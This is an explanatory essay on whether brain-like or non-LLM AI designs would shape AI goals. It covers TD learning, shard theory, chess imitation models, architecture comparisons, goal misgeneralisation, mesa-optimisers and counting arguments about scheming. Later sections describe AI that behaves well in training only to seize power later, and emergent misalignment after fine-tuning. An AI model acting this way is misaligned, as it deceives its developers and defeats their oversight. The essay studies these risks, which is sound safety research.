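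Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* summarises an article reporting strong correlations between language models and the human language network, the brain regions that process language. The article's conclusion that commercial AI is profoundly brain-like seems too strong. Long sentences, rare words and changes of topic probably affect both systems, so part of the correlation could come from the text rather than from shared processing. Brain signals also change slowly, so a model can score well just because neighbouring moments look alike if the sentences used for fitting and testing come from the same passages. Comparisons with simple features, such as sentence length, and tests on entirely new passages help to separate these explanations.

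Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory describes a *Nature* study in which Benjamin Cowley and colleagues tracked neurons in the visual cortex of macaques looking at natural images. The team trained large AI models to predict the neurons' responses, beat competing models by more than 30%, and then compressed the large models into much smaller ones. Because the models learned from the neural recordings themselves, their success isn't evidence that ordinary AI training produces a visual cortex.

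Even a near-perfect match would leave the question of motivation open, because these studies compare networks with parts of the cortex that represent words and images. Two people who read a sentence about a stranger in trouble can understand it in much the same way even if only one of them wants to help.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Animals also have to learn which situations lead to reward, often well before the reward arrives. Temporal-difference learning does this by learning from changes in expectation. The learner keeps an estimate, V(s), of the future reward it can expect from each situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r on the way, its error is

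δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a small fraction of δ to V(s).

Suppose a monkey has learned that a tone sometimes follows a light, and that juice usually follows the tone. Its estimates are 0.3 for the light and 0.8 for the tone. The light comes on and then the tone sounds, but there is no juice yet. With γ = 0.9,

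δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.42

If the monkey adds a tenth of the error to its estimate for the light, the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.342. The monkey has learned that the light is a better sign than it thought, without tasting anything. If the juice then fails to come and the monkey expects no other reward, δ is −0.8, and the estimate for the tone falls to 0.72.

Transformer notes that Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described this algorithm in the 1980s, years before anyone connected it with dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal. Many dopamine neurons behave much as δ does. They fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly, but once an animal has learned that a cue predicts juice, they respond to the cue instead of the juice. If the juice doesn't come, they fall quiet when it was due. This is better evidence for a specific learning rule than neuroscientists have for most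 of the cortex.

A single δ still can't replace backpropagation, because it doesn't indicate which connections caused the error. Brains may have several such signals. According to Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to its own compartments of the brain region where the fly learns associations. The equation also doesn't explain r. It describes how a monkey learns to value a light that predicts juice, but something else has to make juice rewarding.

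### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes thinks this something else is a small, mostly innate part of the brain. In *Two subsystems*, he divides the brain by whether a part "learns from scratch", like a network that starts with random weights. Over 90% of the brain does, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and he calls this the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It runs innate reflexes and supplies the reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.

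*My computational framework for the brain* claims that every part of the neocortex (most of the human cortex) runs the same general learning algorithm, at least to a first approximation. It allows that the algorithm's settings vary between regions, which differ, for example, in their mix of neuron types and in how readily they form new connections.

Catalogues of the cells in the mouse brain provide some support. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* explains that researchers found thousands of distinct cell populations, with the greatest variety in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, not in the much larger cortex. The preprint argues that a general learner can grow by repeating the same parts, whereas each innate behaviour needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to work in the right order, coordinated with breathing. That explanation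 is plausible, but many of those cell types may exist to control swallowing and similar reflexes, so their number is weak evidence of how much human motivation is innate. Having fewer cell types also doesn't prove that the cortex starts out blank, because innate knowledge could be in the wiring.

Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby to reject his picture, because they think evolution gave the mind many specialised modules. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", as if a newborn's cortex were more like a trained network than a random one. Newborns do prefer face-like patterns within minutes of birth. Asterisk's essay offers an explanation that fits Byrnes's view: a separate and mostly innate visual system, the superior colliculus, detects faces before the cortex has learned what a face is.

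It is harder for Byrnes to explain how a fixed set of circuits could reward anything complicated. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires will feel ashamed, but evolution can't have built a detector for scientists. Byrnes proposes that the Learning Subsystem contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the one that accompanies laughter or tears.

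Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. He thinks the hypothalamus triggers it when an animal detects mild danger but is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem, strengthens the inputs that help it predict laughter, and weakens the rest. Over the years, the strengthened inputs come to include neurons that represent teasing or an awkward silence, so the adult laughs at situations that no innate circuit could recognise. Researchers have found laughter circuits in tickled rats. According to Asterisk's essay, which is sympathetic to the theory as a whole, it is "far from validated in its details", and testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects and several years.

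### Copying and caring

Byrnes uses this account to support his claim that people, unlike LLMs, imitate only when they want to. When someone watches a friend wave, her brain predicts sights and sounds, but to wave back, it has to send commands to her own arm muscles. Byrnes sees no direct route from the prediction to the command, so he concludes that the wish to copy, conscious or not, ultimately comes from reward.

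Songbirds are a good illustration because researchers can observe the reward. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. According to Asterisk's essay, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, and the song stops changing. So the bird learns to copy the older bird through reinforcement learning, with resemblance as the reward.

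Human imitation may not always work this way. People pick up a friend's accent or catch a yawn without seeming to want anything. Byrnes can reply that the motive is unconscious, but that makes his claim hard to test.

Byrnes gives several reasons for thinking that kindness also depends on innate drives. If MuZero's reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, as they have for aggression. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* reports that electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus or midbrain has made individual human patients feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. Byrnes also appeals to the philosopher David Hume's principle that facts alone never imply what one ought to do, and bases his example of Ahmed in the ice-cream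 queue on it.

The MuZero example shows only that a system needs some reward, not that the reward must be social. An animal that cared about nothing but food could still learn to cooperate if cooperation got it fed. Byrnes answers that such an animal would cooperate only while it benefited from doing so. If helping others is in its interest 95% of the time, it will learn to recognise the other 5% and behave differently then. He says most people find this hard to imagine because they have social drives, so they can't easily see a sad stranger as just another fact. He also mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and instead made them better at faking it.

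If Byrnes is right, a company that copied only the cortex would have a very capable learner without the part of the brain that makes most people decent. The company's engineers could give the learner nearly any reward function, and they would face the same unsolved problem that Byrnes sees in LeCun's design.

### Could values come from language?

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and AI, agrees with much of this account but gives innate drives a smaller role. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he argues that deep learning researchers already know how to build artificial cortices, by training large networks to find patterns in vast amounts of data. He thinks the language areas of the cortex learn in much the same way as LLMs and end up with similar representations, although brains are very unlikely to use transformers. Byrnes objects that LLMs still can't do everything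 a cortex can, such as run a growing company for years without help.

Millidge attributes such abilities largely to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which he compares to a controller that learns by RL how to prompt an LLM over many steps. Developers have since built agents rather like this, which learn through RL to plan and write notes to themselves. If his comparison holds, an LLM-based agent may already be closer to a brain than Byrnes thinks.

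Millidge thinks that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and culture. Innate rewards are strong when someone is starving or in pain, but they give a comfortable person very little guidance about what to do. He argues that ideas such as honesty or being a good parent then serve as goals that are only loosely tied to innate drives. This would explain why people are often unsure what they want, act against values they profess, and sometimes change those values after a conversation or a book. Millidge warns that the theory is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

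People in different societies disagree sharply about which animals it is wrong to eat, though their hypothalamuses are presumably much the same, so culture must supply a good deal of what people value. But psychopaths grow up with the same language as everyone else and can use moral words well, which is hard to explain if learning moral concepts is enough to make people care about them. Millidge also has to explain why RL would adopt a culture's concepts as goals. Part of his answer is that people pick up behaviour that others approve of, but Byrnes would call the wish for approval an innate social drive.

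### Shard theory

Shard theory, developed by a group of AI alignment researchers, is more optimistic about deep learning. It holds that reward gradually builds up many separate tendencies, or shards, each active in particular situations. When someone tastes ice cream, innate circuits respond to the sugar and fat, and she becomes more inclined to seek it out. Another shard, formed in other circumstances, may make her worry about her health. Her values are the combination of all these shards, and no single goal explains them.

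Critics of current AI often warn that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people ended up wanting ice cream, which didn't exist when their tastes evolved. Supporters of shard theory reply that evolution could shape only the brain's reward circuits and learning process, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the network that makes the decisions. They also point out that a person who never eats ice cream won't come to crave it. They conclude that developers shouldn't reward AI systems for bad actions, though they admit this isn't easy.

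They also think brains and today's leading AI systems learn in broadly the same way, mostly by prediction, with some RL. Most AI researchers weren't trying to imitate the brain, so supporters take the resemblance as a sign that few other methods work well. If so, human values are an example of what such a process can produce, and a reason for some confidence about AI.

Byrnes can accept most of the ice cream story, because it makes desire depend on reward. He would object to comparing an LLM to a child, because the LLM got its first human-like habits by direct imitation, while the child got hers partly from evolved rewards for affection and approval. A brain-like AGI wouldn't automatically have that imitation or those rewards. Careful rewards during its upbringing might still build kind shards, as shard theory suggests, but the people giving the rewards would have to distinguish kindness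 from behavior aimed only at the reward.

Adam Marblestone's view is closer to Byrnes's on this point. He told Transformer that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous", and that the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising models trained on human text. Asterisk's essay finds some hope in the same neuroscience, because studying how the Steering Subsystem produces social instincts could help engineers design a better reward function. But companies have more reason to study the cortex, since most of the useful abilities are there, and they could well learn to copy it first.

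## Does the architecture shape goals, or do the data and the training signal?

A company that copied the design of the cortex would still have to choose what its system learned from and what it was rewarded for. If those choices determine the system's goals, a new architecture matters less for safety than it first seems. Researchers can test this by changing the architecture, the data or the training signal while holding the other two fixed. They have done so, more or less cleanly, for chess styles, prediction errors and how networks represent text, but hardly at all for goals, so the argument has to rest partly on theory.

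### Chess programs trained on people and on themselves

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained the same network framework on games between people on the website Lichess. They made nine models, called Maia, each trained on 12 million games between players in one narrow band of skill. The bands ranged from a rating of about 1100 (weak) to about 1900 (strong). The models were tested on predicting the move a player made in a given position from a real game.

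The strongest version of Leela matched at most 46.0% of human moves. The Maia models matched 50.8% to 52.9% of moves by the players they predicted best. Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches millions of positions, matched 33% to 41%.

Maia differed from Leela in two ways besides its training on human games, and those two differences could account for the entire gap of about seven percentage points. Maia chose its move without searching ahead, and it saw the previous 12 moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding a search to Maia lowered its score by 5 to 10 points, and that seeing the earlier moves raised it by about 3.

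The nine Maia models are a cleaner test, because they differ only in whose games they learned from. Each predicted moves best for players rated close to those it trained on, and did worse as ratings got further away in either direction. Leela's versions showed no such pattern. One matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. So the training games shaped the style of play, including the differences between a mediocre club player and a good one.

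Later systems, using several different networks, have predicted people's moves better. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) combines the older kind of network with attention and covers all skill levels in one model. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a transformer that treats a game as a sentence and each move as a word. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. The two columns below come from different sets of games, so figures are comparable only within a column.

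| System | Main source of its skill | Match on the Maia-2 test | Match on the Allie test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, best version | Hand-written rules and search | 40.4% | |
| Leela, best version | Self-play | 44.5% | |
| Maia, best version | Human games | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Human games | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Human text | | 53.7% |
| Allie | Human games | | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | Human games | | 57.1% |

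Every system in the table that learned from people does better than the two that didn't, whatever its network. GPT-3.5 is the most surprising entry because, as far as Zhang and colleagues know, OpenAI never trained it specifically to play chess. But the network matters too. *Matilda* (2026) compares Maia-2 with the largest Maia-3 on the same games and reports that Maia-3 does better by about 3 points for players rated 900 to 1200 and 9 points for those rated 2500 to 2800. Some of that gain may come from other differences, since Maia-3 also takes earlier positions as input and was trained on different games.

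Monroe and colleagues came closest to the ideal experiment. They trained their design on human games to make Maia-3, and on Leela's self-play games to make a new network for Leela. With the new network, Leela gained over 100 rating points and went on to win tournaments against Stockfish. Both networks learned by imitation, Maia-3 from people and the Leela network from a superhuman program. However, they don't report how often the Leela network chooses the same move as a human player, so readers can't tell how much of the difference in style came from the games alone.

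Their result is still relevant to LLMs, because learning by imitation gives a system human habits only if it imitates people. An LLM trained mostly on the output of systems shaped by RL would imitate those systems instead, even though its developers could truthfully say that it had only learned to predict text.

### Does playing like a person mean wanting what a person wants?

Matching moves measures behaviour, and it usually can't distinguish one goal from another, because the same good move can serve both the goal of winning and the goal of playing as a strong amateur would. The Maia model trained on 1900-rated players chose the same move as the strongest Leela in 63% of positions, nearly as often as it agreed with the Maia trained on the weakest players (65%).

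Imitating human players and trying to win lead to different behavior in a few situations. Maia was better than Leela at predicting human blunders, which don't help a program win. Allie also learned to resign in hopeless positions. People resign out of courtesy or to save time, but resigning never wins a game, so rewarding a program for winning wouldn't teach it to resign.

Allie also shows how easily an imitator can become more like a competitor. Besides predicting moves, its network predicts who will win, which it learned entirely from the results of human games. Zhang and colleagues added a search like AlphaZero's, guided by these predictions. In 7,483 online games involving the various versions and an earlier Maia, the search let Allie play about evenly against opponents rated 2500, about the level of a grandmaster. The network and its training data were unchanged. The search brought Allie's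 choices closer to the moves most likely to win, but its match with human moves didn't fall (55.9%, against 55.7% without search).

I would be wary of taking much more than this from chess. None of these programs can do anything except choose a legal move, so none can reveal what it would do with a wider choice. The experiments are good evidence that data shape habits, and much weaker evidence about lasting aims. *(A program that resigns politely may have no aims at all.)*

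### Swapping the network in a language model

For language models, a cleaner comparison exists, though it measures errors and not behaviour. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used over 6,000 saved models from various stages of training. Some were transformers and others were Mamba models, which use state-space layers. For each model, they compared its error on one body of text, L_x, with its error on a different text or task, L_y. The points for a given training setup fell close to a curve:

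L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest errors the setup could reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. If a change in the setup moves the curve, it has changed how the model carries over what it learned.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the pretraining data greatly altered the relationship between a model's training error and its error on other tasks. Switching from a transformer to Mamba, with the same data and the same way of splitting text into tokens, had little effect. They conclude that two models trained on the same data, with similar training errors, will do about equally well on other tasks, and they ask whether today's architectures have distinct biases.

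This is a striking result for such different designs. But two models can have the same average error on a multiple-choice test and still behave differently when someone asks them to help with a fraud. The researchers' own models also had only about 420 million parameters and no training as assistants.

### Do different networks represent the world alike?

If networks with different designs come to represent the world in similar ways, that's another reason to think design matters less than data. Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known claim of this sort, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. They argued that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across different architectures and between models trained on images and models trained on text.

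To compare two networks, researchers feed the same items to both and record each network's internal numbers. They then compare which items are close together in each network, since the networks encode items differently and the numbers can't be compared directly. For each item, they list its k nearest neighbours in each network and find the share that appears on both lists. For example, "wolf" and "fox" count as shared if both networks place them among the k nearest neighbours of "dog". With n items, unrelated networks would share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, which is 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items.

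Other measures compare the whole pattern of distances, including how far "dog" is from "parliament". Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size inflates these global scores, so bigger models would look more alike even if they had nothing in common. A wider network uses more numbers per item, and with a limited set of items, more numbers produce more chance resemblance. Depth also inflates the scores because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. The number of chances for a lucky match rises from 144 with two 12-layer networks to 2,304 with two 48-layer networks.

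Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that "dog" in one network might be paired with "parliament" in the other, and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After this correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but the exact distances between those neighbours no longer matched.

Researchers still disagree about convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for picking the best layer can itself remove the global trend, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying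 reality from similar representations, and suggests that some of the similarity may be spurious. Whether such a reality exists matters little for predicting how an AI will behave. It's enough that different kinds of networks tend to represent the same things as similar to each other, and that part of the claim has held up best.

### Transformers against state-space models

Most of these comparisons use models that differ in both architecture and training data. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) avoided this by comparing a small transformer, Pythia, with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same dataset. They used sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, such as one that responds to digits. For each transformer feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly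 with its own over a million tokens.

The average correlation between the best-matching features of the transformer and the Mamba model was 0.74. As a baseline, the same comparison between two transformers that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data gave 0.76. Replacing the transformer with a Mamba model therefore changed the features hardly more than training the transformer again would have.

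The best matches, though, were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. Features for more complicated patterns matched less well. Anything like honesty or a wish to please would presumably be complicated, so the agreement is weakest where it would matter most for goals. (Complicated features also matched less well between the two transformers, so the architecture isn't necessarily to blame.)

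Two newer studies broadly agree. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, found no systematic divergence between the features of a small Mamba model and an even smaller Pythia, although some Mamba neurons, which he calls "junk drawer" neurons, responded to unrelated oddities of syntax. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, compared four transformers and a Mamba model. They measured how often a short text had the same nearest neighbour in two models' representations. Pairs of transformers agreed 39% of the time and pairs that included Mamba 23%, compared with 0.6% by chance. On a second set of texts, the figures were 47% and 31%. Different organisations built the transformers using different data, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture alone. Gabriel and colleagues also warn that their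 way of averaging over tokens may understate Mamba's agreement with the transformers.

Transformers and state-space models such as Mamba are organised differently. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) compares the layers a model depends on most with the layers that change most in fine-tuning. In transformers, the first group is mostly near the input and the second mostly near the output. In Mamba models, the two groups partly overlap. Fine-tuning gives an LLM much of its character as an assistant, so the same fine-tuning could conceivably have different side effects in the two designs, though nobody seems to have checked.

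There is little evidence on designs that differ more from ordinary LLMs. Comparisons between ordinary LLMs and text diffusion models seem scarce. Even for image generators, *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) leaves architecture out of its experiments because controlled comparisons are "delicate". *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions, the kind that Yann LeCun's planner would need.

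### The missing experiments on goals

Two models could represent the world in exactly the same way and still have different goals. In the insecure-code experiments, training on a small dataset changed a model's attitude to people, and so little data can't have rebuilt the model's whole picture of the world.

Few studies seem to compare misalignment across architectures. Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in several families of models, but the families differ in data, size and later training as well as architecture. A fair test would train a transformer and a state-space model on the same text, turn them into assistants in the same way, fine-tune them on the same insecure code and then ask them the same questions. The models would have to be large enough to have a recognisable character that fine-tuning could change, which makes the test expensive, though a big company could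 easily afford it.

Goal misgeneralisation would be easier to study. Researchers could rerun the CoinRun experiment with several kinds of network and count how often each ran past the coin. I expect the data to matter more than the network, since moving the coin in some of the training levels corrected most of the errors. But if the coin never moves during training, something other than the data must determine which goal the agent learns.

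### Inductive bias and a robot that fetches boxes

*Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022) defines inductive bias as what makes a learner choose one explanation over others that fit the data about equally well. This bias comes from the architecture, but also from the training method, the objective and the starting weights. *Goal Misgeneralization* explains that when two settings of the weights both do well in training but behave differently elsewhere, the learner's inductive bias and some luck determine which one training finds.

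A toy robot shows how this works. Its designers want it to fetch red boxes. In training, every red box happens to be on the top shelf, and every other box is on the floor. "Fetch red boxes" and "fetch boxes from the top shelf" both fit everything the robot ever sees. The robot gives each box a score and fetches the one with the highest:

score = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2

Here x_1 is the colour signal, x_2 is the shelf signal, and training adjusts the weights w_1 and w_2 until a red box on the top shelf scores 1. Suppose the robot's design makes the shelf signal twice as strong as the colour signal, so a red box on the top shelf has x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 2. A box with neither property has x_1 = x_2 = 0. Any weights with w_1 + 2w_2 = 1 then fit the training data perfectly.

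Gradient descent converges to one of these solutions. It changes each weight in proportion to the signal that the weight multiplies, so if both weights start at zero, w_2 grows twice as fast as w_1, and they stop at w_1 = 0.2 and w_2 = 0.4. Now someone puts a red box on the floor and a blue box on the top shelf.

| Design and starting weights | Score of red box on floor | Score of blue box on top shelf | Robot fetches |
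|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf signal twice as strong, weights start at 0 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Blue |
| Colour signal twice as strong, weights start at 0 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Red |
| Shelf signal twice as strong, weights start at 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | Red |

The first two robots differ only in design, and they have different goals. The third has the same design as the first but starts with weights that already make it favour red boxes. It makes no mistakes in training, so those weights never change.

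If the training had included one red box on the floor, also with a target score of 1, the only weights that fit would have been w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 0, and the first robot would have learned the right goal despite its design. The data limit which goals are possible, and bias determines which of those the system learns, so architecture matters most when the data leave many goals possible.

Real networks have biases of this kind before they have learned anything. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds that the architecture biases networks with random weights toward functions of a particular complexity. With the most common activation functions (the simple rule that each unit applies to its input), these networks overwhelmingly represent smooth, slowly varying functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) replaces those rules with learned ones and finds tasks where the usual bias toward simplicity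 does harm. However, a smooth function isn't the same as a simple goal, and neither paper comes close to supporting a prediction about what an AI would want.

The third robot is the most relevant to LLMs. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) points out that a single architecture can have very different biases depending on its initial weights. An LLM starts RL with weights from pretraining, so human text biases which goals it learns as well as giving it knowledge. A system with the same network, tasks and reward that started RL with random weights might settle on a different goal.

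### Networks that learn to search

Some networks may contain goals in a more literal sense. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a mesa-optimiser, their term for a network that itself searches through possible actions or plans and picks the one that does best by some internal objective. That objective need not match the one that training rewarded.

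"Risks from Learned Optimization" argued that some tasks and designs make a network more likely to learn one general method for finding good actions, rather than a separate habit for each situation. The general method takes less space to store, so varied tasks and any bias towards compact solutions should favour it. But it takes more computation each time the system acts, so a network with few steps in which to think, or a penalty for slow answers, should be more likely to learn habits. A memory that lasts from one step to the next helps the general method because it lets a search continue across steps.

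On this argument, architecture does matter, because a looped model can search for longer before each word than an ordinary transformer can, and people couldn't read that search as they can read written reasoning. Gaining a little efficiency this way would be a bad trade for safety if developers lost most of their ability to see what their models were considering.

Building search into the program around a network, as AlphaZero's designers did, might reduce the pressure on the network to learn its own search, but it doesn't seem to remove that pressure. Monroe and colleagues cite Jenner and others (2024), who found evidence that a Leela transformer had learned to look ahead, even though Leela already has a search outside the network. This is good evidence that training can produce something like planning without anyone building it in. As far as anyone knows, though, that network looks ahead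 to find good chess moves, which is what its designers wanted. Finding learned search therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a mistaken goal.

### Counting the schemers

The most ambitious argument built on these ideas is that a capable AI is likely to be a schemer, meaning that it behaves well in training only to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in a 2023 report. Suppose an AI wants to fill the world with paperclips and understands that it is in training. It has a reason to do whatever its developers want, so that they'll deploy it with its goal intact. An AI that wanted staples would have the same reason, as would one with nearly any other ambitious long-term goal, so all of them would score perfectly in training. Far fewer goals would make an AI behave well for the right reasons. According to the argument, training is therefore more likely to produce a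 schemer.

According to *counting arguments in ai safety*, the general form of a counting argument is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. There are 2^100 ways to label 100 new photographs as cats or dogs, and a flexible enough network could produce any of them while getting every training photograph right. Fewer than one in 10^16 of those labellings has at least 90 right answers. If all the labellings were equally likely, we would expect the network to do no better than a coin flip. Networks often do very well on new photographs because their inductive bias makes some labellings more likely than others.

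This seems to me a decisive reply to the simplest version of the argument, which gives every goal the same probability. Invented numbers show how much depends on that assumption. Say there are 1,000 scheming goals and one honest goal that fit the training. With equal weights, the chance of a schemer is 99.9%. If the learner's bias makes the honest goal 10,000 times as likely as any one of the others, the chance falls to

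1,000 / (1,000 + 10,000) ≈ 9%

A factor of 10,000 is about 13 bits, far less information than pretraining supplies. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) finds that neural networks have far more inductive bias than other flexible learners, so equal weights are a particularly bad model of them.

Carlsmith also considered a looser version, in which the variety of scheming goals is a reason to take scheming seriously but not a way to calculate its probability. One response to Belrose and Pope concedes that the strict version is very weak and counts the looser one as weak evidence too, since the same reasoning would also have led people to expect networks to fail on new photographs. Another reply is that researchers worked hard to find methods that generalise well, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Before those methods existed, people would have been right to worry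 about overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones.

I think the analogy has a bigger weakness. Developers can detect overfitting by testing a network on new photographs, and then change the design. A schemer that understands its situation would pass the new test too. The success of deep learning shows that its biases suit problems where people could measure failure and correct it. That is some reason for optimism about goals, but it isn't a record of success with them.

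CoinRun shows that the danger doesn't depend on how many wrong goals are possible. Running to the right was the most obvious alternative to the goal the designers intended, and anyone who had looked at the training levels could have guessed it. If more capable systems go wrong in the same way, they'll learn whatever is easiest for their training to find. For an LLM, that is probably some character from human writing, at least until it has had a great deal of RL training. For a system that starts from random weights, it might be the reward itself, or something simple that always came with the reward, and nobody can yet tell which from a network's design.

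## Would a new kind of system make AI goals more varied?

An AI system that learned without human text could easily end up with goals that a language model is very unlikely to have, so this kind of design would widen the range of goals developers might produce. How much it would increase the differences in goals among AI systems existing at the same time depends less on the design itself than on how many groups build such systems and how much they copy from one another. Even systems with very different goals could behave very similarly.

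### Any goal with any intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. Even people who seem as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had brains with the same types of neuron in the same layers. Bostrom quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive because they did. Bostrom thinks people make a similar mistake when they expect intelligent machines to have human drives.

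An AI could be even less like people than the alien. The alien evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring, whereas an AI need not care about any of these. Its only final goal (something it wants for its own sake) could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* uses the word "efficiency" instead, because "intelligence" has too many other connotations.

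Yann LeCun's planner is an almost literal example of the idea, because its goal is separate from its knowledge. A programmer who reversed the sign of every cost would get an equally good planner that aimed for whatever the original avoided. An LLM's knowledge and tendencies are harder to separate, since both come largely from the same text and are stored in the same weights. But the insecure-code experiments suggest that they can be at least partly separated.

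The main objection comes from people who believe in objective moral facts, and who may expect a sufficiently intelligent system to discover that filling the world with paperclips is wrong and stop wanting to do it. Bostrom can answer with David Hume's view that beliefs don't motivate anyone without some desire, but he doesn't rely on it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate on their own, a strong enough desire could override them, or a system could be very intelligent without ever forming moral beliefs.

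He also separates intelligence from rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. But the man could still be an excellent planner who, for example, schedules painful dental work for Tuesdays.

These replies seem good enough to defeat the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals. But as the blog post *bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) points out, they depend on a programmer being able to give an AI final goals that are stable and overwhelming. Human goals are often neither. Someone can set out to be a novelist, drift into teaching and be glad of it. If the goals of advanced AI systems shifted like this as they learned, a brilliant system could still have a bizarre goal, but might not keep it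 for long.

### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked. The thesis also doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10^67 orders, but new packs of the same brand nearly always come in the same one, because the factory arranges them that way. Knowing about the factory is therefore much more useful for predicting a new pack's order than counting the possible orders.

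Bostrom suggests three grounds for predicting what an AI will try to do. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it the goal they wanted. It may have inherited its motives from a human template, by which he meant a detailed copy of someone's brain, though he warned that the copying could corrupt the person's values. Or its situation may give it the same reasons to act whatever its goal is. LLMs have since turned out to inherit a lot from people through text, a route he didn't mention.

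Training on human text makes human-like goals much more likely, but it doesn't rule out others. Human writing includes villains and fictional AIs that only want to make paperclips, and enough reinforcement learning (RL) might give an LLM a goal that nobody has ever written about. So systems that start as LLMs could already have a wide range of goals. Training without human text would mainly remove the bias towards human-like ones.

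They would then need a reward or cost function to replace it. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes sees one advantage programmers will have over evolution. Evolution could only design innate drives, which then shaped people's desires over their lifetimes. Programmers will be able to choose the drives directly, so there is one fewer step at which the result can differ from what the designer wanted. But they would still need to know which drives to choose, which is the problem Byrnes sees in LeCun's design.

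### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes thinks that in the end it hardly matters whether LLMs reach superintelligence or something else replaces them. He sets out the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*:

1. An AI that can run an innovative company for years, or invent a new science, must have some way of finding the right actions, because random ones would practically never work. Only two ways work in practice. The AI can imitate skilled people, or it can be consequentialist, which means that it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about.
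2. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence must be consequentialist.
3. Consequentialist systems are ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

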